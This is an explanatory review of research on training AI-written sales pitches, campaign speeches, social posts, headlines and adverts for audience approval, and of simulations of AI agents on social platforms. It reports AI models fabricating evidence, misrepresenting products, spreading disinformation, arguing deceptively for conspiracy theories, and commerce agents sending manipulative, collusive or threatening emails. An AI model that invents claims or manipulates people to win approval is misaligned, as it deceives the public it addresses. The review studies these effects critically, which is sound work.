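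El and Zou count populist language as a harm because they think it oversimplifies issues, erodes trust in institutions and deepens polarisation, though they accept that it can express genuine public feeling. A reader who sees it as ordinary campaigning could reasonably leave it out of the total.

The researchers checked the probes by hand on 100 messages, with ten positive and ten negative cases for each probe. Human and automated labels agreed on 18 of 20 messages for each probe except unsafe encouragement, where they agreed on 16. The paper attributes that probe's errors to missed cases. However, it is unclear from the description whether the researchers chose the ten positive cases because the probe had flagged them. If they did, the errors would be false alarms.

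Ten negative cases per probe are also too few to measure rare harms well. If the probe wrongly flagged 1% of honest pitches, those errors alone would account for Qwen's initial misrepresentation rate of 0.91%, yet a check of ten honest pitches would probably show no errors. False alarms at a constant rate would not create an increase after training, but they could if livelier writing triggered more of them.

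### A different audience

El and Zou repeated the experiments with personas that had no biographies, only a randomly chosen age, sex, education level, income level and urban or rural home. Training again improved every win rate. The average gains were larger than before in sales and elections, but the harms changed much more. The table gives the average relative change across both models and both training methods.

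| Harm | Personas with biographies | Personas with demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populism in elections | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Disinformation in elections | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | +22.1% | −5.7% |
| Disinformation on social media | +71.1% | +9.2% |

With the demographic audience, 7 of the 20 harm rates fell. Populism and misrepresentation increased for both models under both methods, so those increases are more dependable findings. Populism also has much larger counts, since the probe flagged more than a fifth of the speeches even before training.

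El and Zou suggest that populist and exaggerated language appeals to people of all backgrounds, while disinformation and unsafe encouragement may appeal to worldviews or experiences that only the biographies describe. Some of the rates are based on very few messages, so chance could also explain much of the difference.

A model can win more often without becoming more dishonest on these measures. Under rejection fine-tuning with the demographic audience, Llama's share of likes rose by 5.1 points, while its disinformation fell by 25.1% and its unsafe encouragement by 7.7%. The paper's conclusion that competitive optimisation "consistently erodes alignment" (makes models behave less as people would want) is therefore too strong.

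### The sales test with people

A simulated audience might reward writing that people dislike, so El and Zou tested one trained sales model on human participants. They recruited 40 people, of whom 38 passed the attention checks. For each of about 25 products, participants read two descriptions and chose the one that would make them more likely to buy. The trained model won 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% it had won in simulation.

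The paper's significance test (*p* ≈ 0.00016) treats all 925 choices as independent, but they concern only 49 products, or about 19 choices per product. If one description of a product was better, most people would prefer it, so 19 people agreeing would be weaker evidence than 19 separate tests. If answers about the same product had a correlation of 0.15, the result would be only just significant at the 5% level. The advantage is probably real, but its size is less certain than the close match with the simulation suggests.

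The test provides little evidence about whether people reward misrepresentation. The probe flagged about 2.6% of this model's pitches, so a set of 49 would contain about one. People preferred the trained model's writing, but almost none of the writing they saw contained the measured harm. The test also did not cover campaign speeches or social media posts.

People also differ from simulated customers in ways that a forced choice can't reveal. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared language-model customers with real ones, using 2,790 sales conversations with known outcomes. After a sales pitch, the simulated customers kept deliberating 75% of the time, and the real ones 45%. The study concludes that a sales agent trained on simulated customers is being tested on an "easy, biased population", and that the simulation is least faithful for people who decide not to buy. El and Zou's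 shoppers always bought from one of the two sellers, so a pitch that seemed dishonest could never lead a shopper to reject both.

### How much competition the experiment contained

During training, a draft's only competitor was another draft by the same model. The training data might have been almost the same if the personas had scored each draft separately and the researchers had kept the one with the higher score. The models competed against separate opponents only in tests after training. No model was retrained in response to a rival's new style, as would happen in an escalation race. To isolate the effect of rivalry, researchers could train one version on scores for single messages, one against a rival that never changes, and one against a rival that also retrains after every round.

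The audience's choices might not be the only cause of the increase in harm, either. When trainers keep one draft of every two, the share that contains invented figures can at most double, even if the audience always prefers those drafts. Qwen's social media rate started at 1.66%, so selection could raise the share in the training data to at most about 3.3%. But the trained models reached 3.97% and 4.79%. The difference may be due to chance, or training may have amplified a pattern in the winning drafts. Fine-tuning might also make a small model less accurate whichever drafts it is trained on. Training another copy on randomly chosen drafts would measure that effect.

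Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, show why such a control matters. They simulated markets of 20 agents that all used the same model but had different written instructions. The agents solved arithmetic problems, and when one went bankrupt, its instructions were replaced with a rewritten copy of a successful agent's. In a market that fined agents for wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In a control that removed agents and chose their replacements at random, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With ten runs, the control's increase could be chance, but without the control, all the improvement would have looked like the result of selection.

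Selection did have a harmful side effect in a market that charged agents for the length of their output and ignored errors. Accuracy fell to 10%, well below the control, because selection favored agents that wrote less, and those agents also reasoned less. Nobody rewarded wrong answers, and the agents received no feedback and didn't know the payment rule. Invented figures could spread the same way if they tend to accompany a style that audiences like.

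### The argument for a race to the bottom

El and Zou base their wider warning on economic incentives as well as their results. A company, candidate or influencer that trains a model on audience approval gets the extra sales, votes or likes, while the public suffers most of the harm from any deception. The deployer pays for that harm only if a court finds it liable. Telling the models to stay truthful didn't prevent the increases in harm, and people preferred the trained sales model too. AI assistants may come to do much of the shopping, in which case training on simulated buyers would closely match real use.

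The tests between trained models provide a check on part of this argument. The next table shows the first channel's share of likes when both channels write their posts with Qwen.

| First channel's model | Rival untrained | Rival uses RFT | Rival uses TFB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50.0% | 44.6% | 42.5% |
| RFT | 55.4% | 50.0% | 46.4% |
| TFB | 57.5% | 53.6% | 50.0% |

Each channel gets its largest share by using text feedback, whatever its rival does. Both would therefore adopt it and each return to a 50% share, but about 48 of every thousand posts would contain invented figures, up from 17. This matches the fixed-pool version of the warehouse-fire example.

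With Llama, the same reasoning gives a different result. Rejection fine-tuning does slightly better than text feedback, so both channels would adopt it, and posts with invented figures would fall from 78 per thousand to 66. Posts that encourage unsafe behaviour would rise from about 10 per thousand to 12. Competition gives operators a reason to train on audience feedback, but whether this makes their content more or less honest depends on the model, the audience and the type of harm. The calculation covers only one round, so it doesn't show whether a channel would gain by training again once its rival had caught up.

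When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election job as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media jobs. Training raised the model's win rate in sales by 4.9 to 8.1 points. The gains on social media were smaller, and text feedback with the biographical personas lowered the win rate by one point. The paper gives no harm rates for these models. A provider can refuse a job only on its own service, so anyone could still repeat the election experiment with Qwen or Llama on rented hardware.

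### Similar experiments by other researchers

There seems to be no direct replication with the same tasks and audiences. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment, in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained models to persuade, but without a rival. One model acted as the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, and had to argue from a fixed list of evidence. A second model played a juror and reported how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor's reward was the change in that probability after three rounds of argument, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

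After 100 training steps against a stubborn juror, Qwen3-8B, the base model that El and Zou used, increased its average change in the probability from 0.37 to 0.86. The number of fabricated claims per trial rose from about one to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more in two tasks outside their training, selling a house and giving nutrition advice. The prosecutor had no competitor, so optimising for an audience's response is enough to produce this harm. Nearly every trial contained false information after training against the stubborn juror, compared with 73% after training against a neutral one.

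Logical argument was also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward didn't distinguish it from fabrication. Training also made the models worse at recognising invented claims as false, especially when judging them mid-argument. This may help explain why El and Zou's instructions to stay faithful to the source had limited effect, since a model can't follow such an instruction if it fails to identify its own inventions as false.

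Training of this kind does not always have a large effect. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to favour a business's interests in situations such as a customer asking for a refund. The model's deception rate was 21% before training and 23–25% afterwards. In a separate test, reinforcement learning on the business's reward changed the rate by only two percentage points. The researchers used fairly little training data and warn that other methods could have a larger effect.

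Two experiments come closer to testing rivalry. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents bid for contracts, review their own and their opponent's actions, and rewrite their strategies. Where the rules allowed deception, one model's win rate rose from 12% to 56% after the rewriting, and it made more deceptive claims. The agents adapted to an opponent but could revise their strategies only once, so the experiment can't show whether deception would have kept increasing.

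*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) followed rivals for much longer, analysing 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. About 12.6% of the emails contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. An agent's odds of sending such an email were 1.65 times as high if the recipient had recently sent it one. Replying in kind could drive escalation, but the odds of such an email fell by about 10% every 30 simulated days, to roughly a quarter of their starting level by the end of the year. The odds also fell within individual agents' records, so the bankruptcy of the worst offenders can't fully explain the decline. The agents were writing to competitors, not to an audience, and nobody retrained them on the results.

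## Optimising AI text for clicks and persuasion in tests on people

Nextdoor and Meta have both used real users' clicks to improve AI-written text and got more clicks, but neither reported whether the text became less accurate or more sensational. Researchers did check accuracy in experiments on political persuasion, and found that most of the changes that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate.

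### The engagement pipeline

Commercial systems of this kind follow much the same loop:

1. A language model writes several versions of a headline, advert or subject line.
2. A reward model, which is a second model trained on past responses, predicts which version will do best.
3. The operator publishes the winner, or trains the first model to write more text like it.
4. Users' responses become new training data, and the loop starts again.

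Predicting which headline will get more clicks now takes little computing power and is fairly accurate. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Upworthy's headline tests in 43 minutes on one Apple M5 Max chip. Given two headlines for the same article, the model picked the one that had won more clicks in 86.5% of 2,892 later pairs. The same model without click training was right for 53.7%, little better than chance, and Claude Opus 5.5, a much larger model, was right for 72.1% with only a prompt. These pairs had clearly different click rates, so everyday choices would be harder. When the trained model had to pick the winner from all the headlines in a test, usually about four, it was right 46% of the time.

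The model without click training preferred headlines phrased as questions, although questions lowered clicks at Upworthy. El and Zou also used a model without click training to simulate their audience, so real readers might have rewarded different posts.

Jung and An had much less success predicting watch time. On a Chinese short-video app, no model that saw only the captions did much better than chance at picking which of two videos a user would watch longer. A text-based reward model may therefore learn to predict clicks long before it can predict whether viewers are satisfied.

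An operator can also combine predictions with live testing. *LOLA* (2024) treats a model's forecast for each headline as if it came from a certain number of earlier impressions. The forecast matters most at the start of a test, and real clicks gradually outweigh it. A small site can therefore start with forecasts based on another site's readers.

### Nextdoor's email subject lines

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, sends its users emails that each contain one post. The subject line used to be the first few words of the post. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tried using ChatGPT to write better subject lines, which at first got fewer clicks. For one post, ChatGPT wrote "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" Its click rate was 56% of the rate for the post's own opening, "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get". The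 researchers thought ChatGPT's version looked like marketing. The original also breaks off before it reveals what the petition is for, which may have made people curious.

The researchers then trained a small version of GPT-3 as a reward model, using about 50,000 examples that showed which subject line got more clicks. It picked the more-clicked line about 67% of the time. In the final system, the reward model chose between ChatGPT's subject line and the post's first words. The table compares visits to Nextdoor with those under the old method.

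| Source of the subject line | Change in visits |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT writes its own | −6.5% |
| ChatGPT extracts a phrase from the post | −2.8% |
| The reward model chooses between an extracted phrase and the first words | +1% |

The final system also raised weekly active users by 0.4% and advertising revenue by 1%. ChatGPT's lines were still worse on average, so the gain came from using them only where the reward model predicted they would do better.

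The main safeguard against invented content was an instruction to extract the most interesting part of the post without editing it, but this left the model free to choose the most dramatic detail. One post began "Good morning neighbors", and ChatGPT took the subject line "My boyfriend decided to leave me took the only car" from further down. It replaced another post's "Friends of ours!" with a line about a firework setting a condo on fire. Both replacements got more clicks and were more informative than the greetings.

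Zeng and colleagues describe the reward model as a second safeguard, against misleading or spam-like lines. But it had learned only from clicks, so it would reject a misleading line only if it predicted that people wouldn't click on it. The company also checked the model's predictions every day and retrained it if accuracy fell by more than 10%, so the system kept up with any change in users' tastes.

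The paper reports no measure of accuracy or sensationalism. A later paper on the company's systems, *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), states that such tasks pose "no evaluation challenge" because engagement metrics are available.

Generating more drafts didn't clearly help. When the reward model chose the best of five drafts, the predicted score was 1.42 times that of a single draft, but a live test of three and five drafts found no promising further gain. The researchers suspect that the live test was noisy. Luck probably also inflated the predicted improvement, as it inflates the winners' results in small headline tests.

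### Meta's advert text

Advertisers on Facebook can use Meta's Text Generation tool to write alternative versions of an advert they have written. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained AdLlama, a new model for this tool, on click data.

They began with about 7 million pairs of human-written adverts. The two adverts in each pair were identical except for the body text, and each had at least 2,000 impressions. A reward model learned to predict which text had the higher click rate, and was right for about 57% of pairs it had not seen before. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the writing model to maximise

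*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* × drift − *α* × length(*y*)

Here *x* is the original text, *y* is the rewritten version and *r* is the reward model's score. Drift measures how far the model's writing has moved from the starting model's, and *β* and *α* set the size of the two penalties. No term in the formula rewards accuracy, and the drift penalty discourages large changes in the writing whether they make an advert more or less honest.

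When training ran too long, the predicted score kept rising while the text became irrelevant or repetitive. The researchers therefore chose an earlier version of the model, using a second reward model and a few human judgements.

From February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate selected examples. The advertisers created about 640,000 versions of their adverts. The click rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The paper's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 13% for the increase.

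Better writing may not explain all of the gain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions, and Meta's delivery system favours the versions that perform best, so part of the gain may come from having more versions to choose from. The two groups were also competing for the same users. Advertisers with AdLlama did not get more impressions, but some of their extra clicks may otherwise have gone to other adverts. If every advertiser had used AdLlama, the gain could have been smaller, as it was for the web pages in *C-SEO Bench*.

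Jiang and colleagues report clicks, impressions and numbers of adverts, but not whether they became less accurate or more exaggerated. An advertiser had to approve each version before it ran, which should have caught some invented features, but advertisers also profit from mistakes that make their products look better. The model was trained only once, on adverts written by people, so the test can't show what would happen if each new model learned from clicks on the previous model's adverts. The researchers suggest this as a next step.

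*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) does use clicks from live adverts, and defines success as beating the human-written text for the same item. Its objective is to maximise the average of

click rate of the AI text − click rate of the human text

The human text is fixed, so subtracting its click rate lowers every AI version's score by the same amount and doesn't change which version is best. Training would therefore push the text in the same direction without a human rival, even though the setup looks like competition.

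### Persuasion and accuracy

The largest test of whether optimisation makes AI text less accurate concerns political opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers then used AI to check the 466,769 factual claims the models had made. On a sample of 198 messages, the AI's accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

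The researchers tried two ways of training models to persuade. In the first, they fine-tuned the models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In the second, they used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict changes in opinion. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect, much as Nextdoor's system chose between subject lines.

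Training after a model's initial development raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. The reward model increased a small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, at least as large as the effect of GPT-4o's August 2024 version. The table shows how persuasion and accuracy changed together. The first two rows are averages for a small and a large Llama model, and the third compares two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained differently.

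| Change | Effect on opinion, in points | Share of claims rated accurate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Fine-tuning on successful conversations made these models more accurate, whereas El and Zou's models mostly became less accurate after training on winning drafts. This may be because El and Zou's models learned from their own drafts, while many of the successful conversations probably came from stronger models such as GPT-4o.

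Prompting raised persuasiveness by up to 27%. The most effective of eight prompts told the model to focus on facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive, but it also made the most persuasive models less accurate. In the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this prompt, compared with 78% with the others. GPT-4.5's share of accurate claims fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

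Across all the experiments, 81% of claims were accurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. By a rough calculation, a participant who talked to the most persuasive systems heard about 16 true claims and 7 false ones, compared with 5 true and 1 false in the average conversation.

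The persuasion doesn't seem to have come from the false claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one Llama model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across the experiments, conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. A model that has to produce 25 claims instead of 10 probably uses up its best evidence and then adds claims with weaker support.

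### Why persuasion rewards facts

The number of factual claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the conditions, and 75% among models trained by commercial developers. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more change in opinion. Appeals to the participant's moral values were less persuasive than the basic prompt, and tailoring the argument to the participant added less than half a point on average.

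In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) found no significant overall difference between AI and human persuaders, but large differences between models and types of conversation. In later experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) told AI to rely on information and found that it moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. When they limited the AI to human speed and message length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The AI also used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders, so exaggerated language can't explain its advantage.

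This is almost the opposite of headline writing, where withholding detail often won Upworthy more clicks. A persuader already has the person's attention and gains by supplying detail. The same operator could use a vague, alarming title to win the click and a script full of facts to change the viewer's mind. Two such operators competing to persuade would have a reason to add more claims, but not necessarily more frightening ones.

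The size of these effects depends on people staying for a long conversation, and participants were paid to start one. A 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved opinions by only about 7 points, while a conversation with the same model moved them 41–52% more. The effects also fade. Among people Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

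Readers provide little protection against false claims in these conversations. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The risk of losing credibility can't restrain a persuader if its audience never discovers the falsehoods.

It is less clear whether a warning would help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduces persuasion. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, found no clear effect from a similar warning, though its results don't rule out a reduction of up to about 6 points.

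### Keeping the effect without the falsehoods

*Just the Facts* also tested which parts of a conversation matter. An AI that provided relevant facts without trying to persuade lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 11.6 points, about as much as an AI that was trying to persuade. The effect was much weaker only when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. Another version wrote half as many words and made about a third fewer claims, and its effect was not detectably smaller. A persuader may therefore be able to drop its weakest claims without becoming much less persuasive, at least when the facts support its case.

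*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared AI that argued for conspiracy theories with AI that argued against them. Participants chose a theory they were unsure about, and fact-checking rated about nine in ten of these theories false. In one experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate, truthful arguments. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale and, in brackets, the share of relevant claims that were false.

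| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 (26.5%) | −12.1 (11.8%) |
| Standard | +11.9 (22.8%) | −12.9 (4.5%) |
| Standard, told to be truthful | +4.6 (5.9%) | −11.0 (4.0%) |

The instruction hardly reduced the AI's effect when it argued against a theory, but removed nearly two-thirds of that effect when it argued for one. A campaign with a sound case could therefore accept such a rule without falling behind its rivals, while one with a false case would have a strong reason to avoid it.

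In about 15% of conversations, the model failed to argue for the theory, which explains part of the reduction. In the rest, it had 64% of the standard model's effect, apparently by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context. Checking claims one by one would miss this kind of deception.

Similar instructions to be truthful had much less effect on El and Zou's models, which had been trained on an audience's votes. Costello and colleagues did no such training in their experiment with the truthful prompt, so an instruction that works on a standard model may stop working once an operator has tuned the model for approval.

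The choice of model also matters. Costello and colleagues told four newer models to argue for a conspiracy theory and allowed them to invent evidence. Of GPT-5.2's claims, 3.6% were false, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief in it fell by 14 points. An operator who wanted to spread such theories could use one of the other three models.

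After a conversation arguing against a false theory, the share of participants who said they would post something critical of it rose by 22 points. After a conversation arguing for the theory, the share who said they would post in support rose by no more than 9 points with any model, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Participants were only stating intentions about practice posts, but the results suggest that an agent rewarded for shares would gain less from promoting such theories than one rewarded for changing beliefs.

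Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, try to separate legitimate appeal from exaggeration. As a language model writes a headline, two guide models score the unfinished text and shift the probabilities of the next word, one towards chosen engaging features and the other away from clickbait. The guides were trained on Reuters headlines and on clickbait versions that GPT-4o-mini wrote, such as "You won't believe the impact of North Carolina's bathroom law." The operator sets the strength of the clickbait penalty, and would need a live test to find out how many clicks the headline loses to a rival written without one.

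## What groups of AI agents post when they share a platform

In El and Zou's training, a draft competed only with another draft by the same model. Other researchers have studied hundreds or thousands of agents that read and react to one another's posts. Some ran simulations in which AI agents play human users, and others studied Moltbook, a real website whose users are AI agents. In both settings, a few accounts won most of the attention. But winning attention rarely changed how an agent wrote afterwards, so these studies are better evidence of what agents notice than of whether they escalate sensationalism.

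### How a simulated platform works

Researchers give each agent a persona, a short text that describes a person's age, job, politics and interests. The software picks an agent and shows it a feed of posts. A language model reads the persona and the feed, then writes a post, reposts someone else's, follows another user or does nothing. Each action can change what other agents see next, and the process repeats thousands of times. Some simulations also give agents a memory of past interactions.

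Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a platform of this kind with 500 agents, whose personas came from a survey of American voters. Each feed held ten posts, five from accounts the agent followed and five popular posts from accounts it didn't follow. After 10,000 steps, the platform showed three familiar problems:

- **Segregation:** Only about 8% of follows crossed party lines.
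- **Inequality:** The top 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of the reposts.
- **A bias towards partisans:** Strongly partisan users had slightly more followers and reposts. The correlations were 0.11 and 0.09, so partisanship accounted for only about 1% of the variation.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms or ranking by engagement. Their standard feed favoured popular posts, so the better evidence comes from a version that replaced the five popular posts with the newest ones. In that version, segregation was no lower and the link between partisanship and attention grew stronger, but inequality fell sharply because posts no longer gained visibility from being popular. Ranking by engagement therefore explains much of the inequality on this platform, but not the segregation or the advantage of partisan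 users.

The table shows how this change and five others affected the platform. Larooij and Törnberg deliberately made the changes more drastic than a real company would accept.

| Change to the platform | Most followers of any user | Party segregation | Link between partisanship and attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | About 8% of follows cross party lines | Weak |
| Newest posts first | 56 | No improvement | Stronger |
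| Less popular posts first | 132 | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| More posts by political opponents | 188 | Little change | Little change |
| Empathetic and well-reasoned posts first | 168 | About 13% of follows cross party lines | Much weaker |
| Follower and repost counts hidden | 190 | Little change | Little change |
| Biographies hidden | 192 | Little change | Little change |

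Promoting empathetic and well-reasoned posts did most to reduce the partisans' advantage, but it also concentrated attention on a small number of high-scoring posts.

The study measured how partisan each post's author was, but not how sensational the post was. Each agent kept the same persona throughout, so a partisan agent whose posts did well did not become more partisan as a result. The simulation can show which agents an audience favours, but not whether agents become more extreme to win that audience.

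*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) describes another simulation, in which the agents' opinions could change. Each agent held one of 11 positions on a topic, from strongly against to strongly in favour. When an agent posted, a language model decided how each reader's position would change. Recommendations either created new connections between users or showed a post to more users.

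Both kinds of recommendation tended to make opinions more spread out and further from neutral. The differences from a network without recommendations were at most 0.12, on measures that run from 0 to 1. Agents had no memory and gained nothing when others read their posts, so the increase came from which posts each agent read, not from an incentive to write more extreme ones.

### A model trained on simulated engagement

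Training a model to win engagement doesn't necessarily make it more extreme. Coppolillo, Cinus and colleagues (2024), in *Engagement-Driven Content Generation with Large Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train a model that posts to a simulated network. Every user in the network has an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour), and a separate classifier scores each post on the same scale. A user engages with a post only if

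|post's score − user's opinion| ≤ *ε*

where *ε* is how far from their own view users will tolerate. When a user engages, that user's followers see the post too. The model's reward is

√(readability score × number of users who engaged)

The readability score is the school grade level needed to understand the text, so more complex wording raises the reward. But Upworthy's readers preferred simpler headlines.

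The trained model learned to match the sentiment of its posts to the opinions in the network. If most users are negative about a topic, for example, a negative post spreads furthest. In this model, extreme posts gain engagement only when the audience is already extreme, and lose it when most users are moderate.

Posters also don't compete for attention, because each post spreads independently of the others. Suppose a poster has 100 followers, 60 with an opinion of 0.5 and 40 with an opinion of 0.9, and *ε* is 0.15. The best post scores about 0.5 and engages 60 people. A second poster with the same followers could write the same post and also engage those 60, because a user can engage with both.

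The outcome changes if the model is extended so that each user has time for only one post. Two posters at 0.5 would then get 30 users each, so one of them would gain by moving to 0.9 and attracting the other 40. Competition would make that poster more extreme, but the escalation would stop there, because each poster would then serve one group and neither would gain by going further.

### Personas that exaggerate politics

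The extremism in a simulation may come from the personas rather than from anything that happens on the platform. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) tested this on the platform Larooij and Törnberg had built. The personas were again based on a survey of American voters, who had rated parties, politicians and groups from 0 to 100. In the persona's description, a rating of 90 or more became "You love" that person or group, and a rating of 10 or less became "You hate". One persona described a woman who was only "slightly liberal" but also a strong Democrat who loved Joe Biden and hated Donald Trump.

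Before the agents interacted, the researchers gave them a questionnaire about the two parties. The gap between the agents' ratings of their own party and the other party was about 15 points wider than it was for the real respondents. Every Democratic and Republican agent described people in the other party as hypocritical, selfish and mean.

The researchers then removed statements from the personas without changing the platform. They first removed what each agent loved and hated, then its party, and finally its 2020 vote, leaving its general ideology and the issues it cared about. With the full personas, almost no follows crossed party lines. As statements were removed, the share of follows that did rose towards the 21.5% that an earlier study had found among American state legislators on Twitter. Strongly partisan agents also lost some of their advantage in reposts. Removing the same statements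 only from the biographies that other agents could read made little difference.

No version of the personas matched real users on every measure. When the researchers removed the "love" and "hate" statements, the agents' ratings of the parties matched the survey, but the agents still followed almost nobody from the other side. Democratic agents followed opponents at realistic rates only after the researchers also removed their party and vote, but then their ratings of the parties were too similar.

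Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the personas give every survey answer too much weight. A survey asks people for their opinion of a politician even if they seldom think about politics, and the persona turns that answer into a standing instruction. Adding "You love soccer" or "You hate soccer" didn't make the agents less political, but as the political statements disappeared, agents increasingly divided over soccer.

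If an agent's prompt includes hatred of the other party, its hostility 5,000 steps later is not evidence that the platform radicalised it. The comparisons between feeds in Larooij and Törnberg's study are more reliable, because the personas were the same in each. But the results of these comparisons may still depend on the personas. Showing agents more posts by political opponents was unlikely to work if their prompts included hatred of those opponents, but it might do more for agents with milder personas.

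Agents can also be too bland, because language models tend to write neutral or mildly positive text unless instructed otherwise. This is probably because developers train them to be agreeable. A simulation without personas may therefore miss conflict that real people would produce, and one with strongly worded personas may exaggerate it.

A simulation's settings can also hide an effect. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reports that a curated feed can make agents more active than a chronological one, but the difference was hard to see when agents used up all the actions the software allowed them. Instructions to behave more realistically weakened the effect, which also varied with the size of the language model.

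Simulations sometimes agree with experiments on people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) tested three ways to increase engagement with verified news among 13,835 agents reading real Twitter posts. Moving news higher in the feed worked best. The researchers compared the results of another method, adding news to the feed, with those of a similar study of people. The effects went in the same direction and were similar in size relative to the amount of news added. This supports using simulations to choose which ideas to test on people, but engagement with news is easier to simulate than the spread of extremism.

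### Who gets the upvotes on Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum similar to Reddit, where AI agents post, comment and vote while people watch. Its agents run on their owners' computers, and no experimenter assigns their personas. A security flaw reported in the first week suggested that the site did little to check whether an agent or a person ran an account, so people may have written some of the posts.

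*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna et al., 2026) analysed 20,040 posts from Moltbook's first 12 days and found that upvotes were distributed very unequally. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every account has the same number of upvotes and approaches 1 if a single account has them all, was 0.992. The top 1% of accounts had received 97% of the upvotes. The number of posts per account was much less unequal, with a coefficient of 0.601.

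Without the top 1% of accounts, the coefficient for upvotes was still 0.786. The exact figure for the whole site is doubtful, though. Price and colleagues record a post with 886,840 upvotes. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports none with more than 7,858 among 1.3 million posts collected over 40 days. In that dataset, the top 1% of agents received 43.5% of the upvotes, and the coefficient was between 0.90 and 0.93. Both datasets show extreme inequality, but to different degrees.

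Such inequality could encourage escalation if sensational posts got the most upvotes, but there is little sign that they did. Arriving early seems to have mattered far more. The first quarter of accounts to post averaged 1,692 upvotes each and the last quarter averaged 1.9, partly because early accounts had more days to collect votes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no relationship between a post's upvotes and its length or whether it contained a link, but they didn't measure how sensational posts were.

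How sensational the site looks depends on the measure. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) classified about two-thirds of posts as neutral in tone and only 0.03% as mainly angry. Zerhoudi and colleagues used different categories, labelling 33% of posts and comments as "edgy", meaning ironic, exaggerated or mildly provocative, and another 17% as manipulative, which includes appeals to fear. Both results may be right, because a post can make an exaggerated claim in a calm tone. Neither study applied its labels to posts by people, so neither shows whether the agents were more sensational than human users would have been.

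### Negative posts and neutral replies

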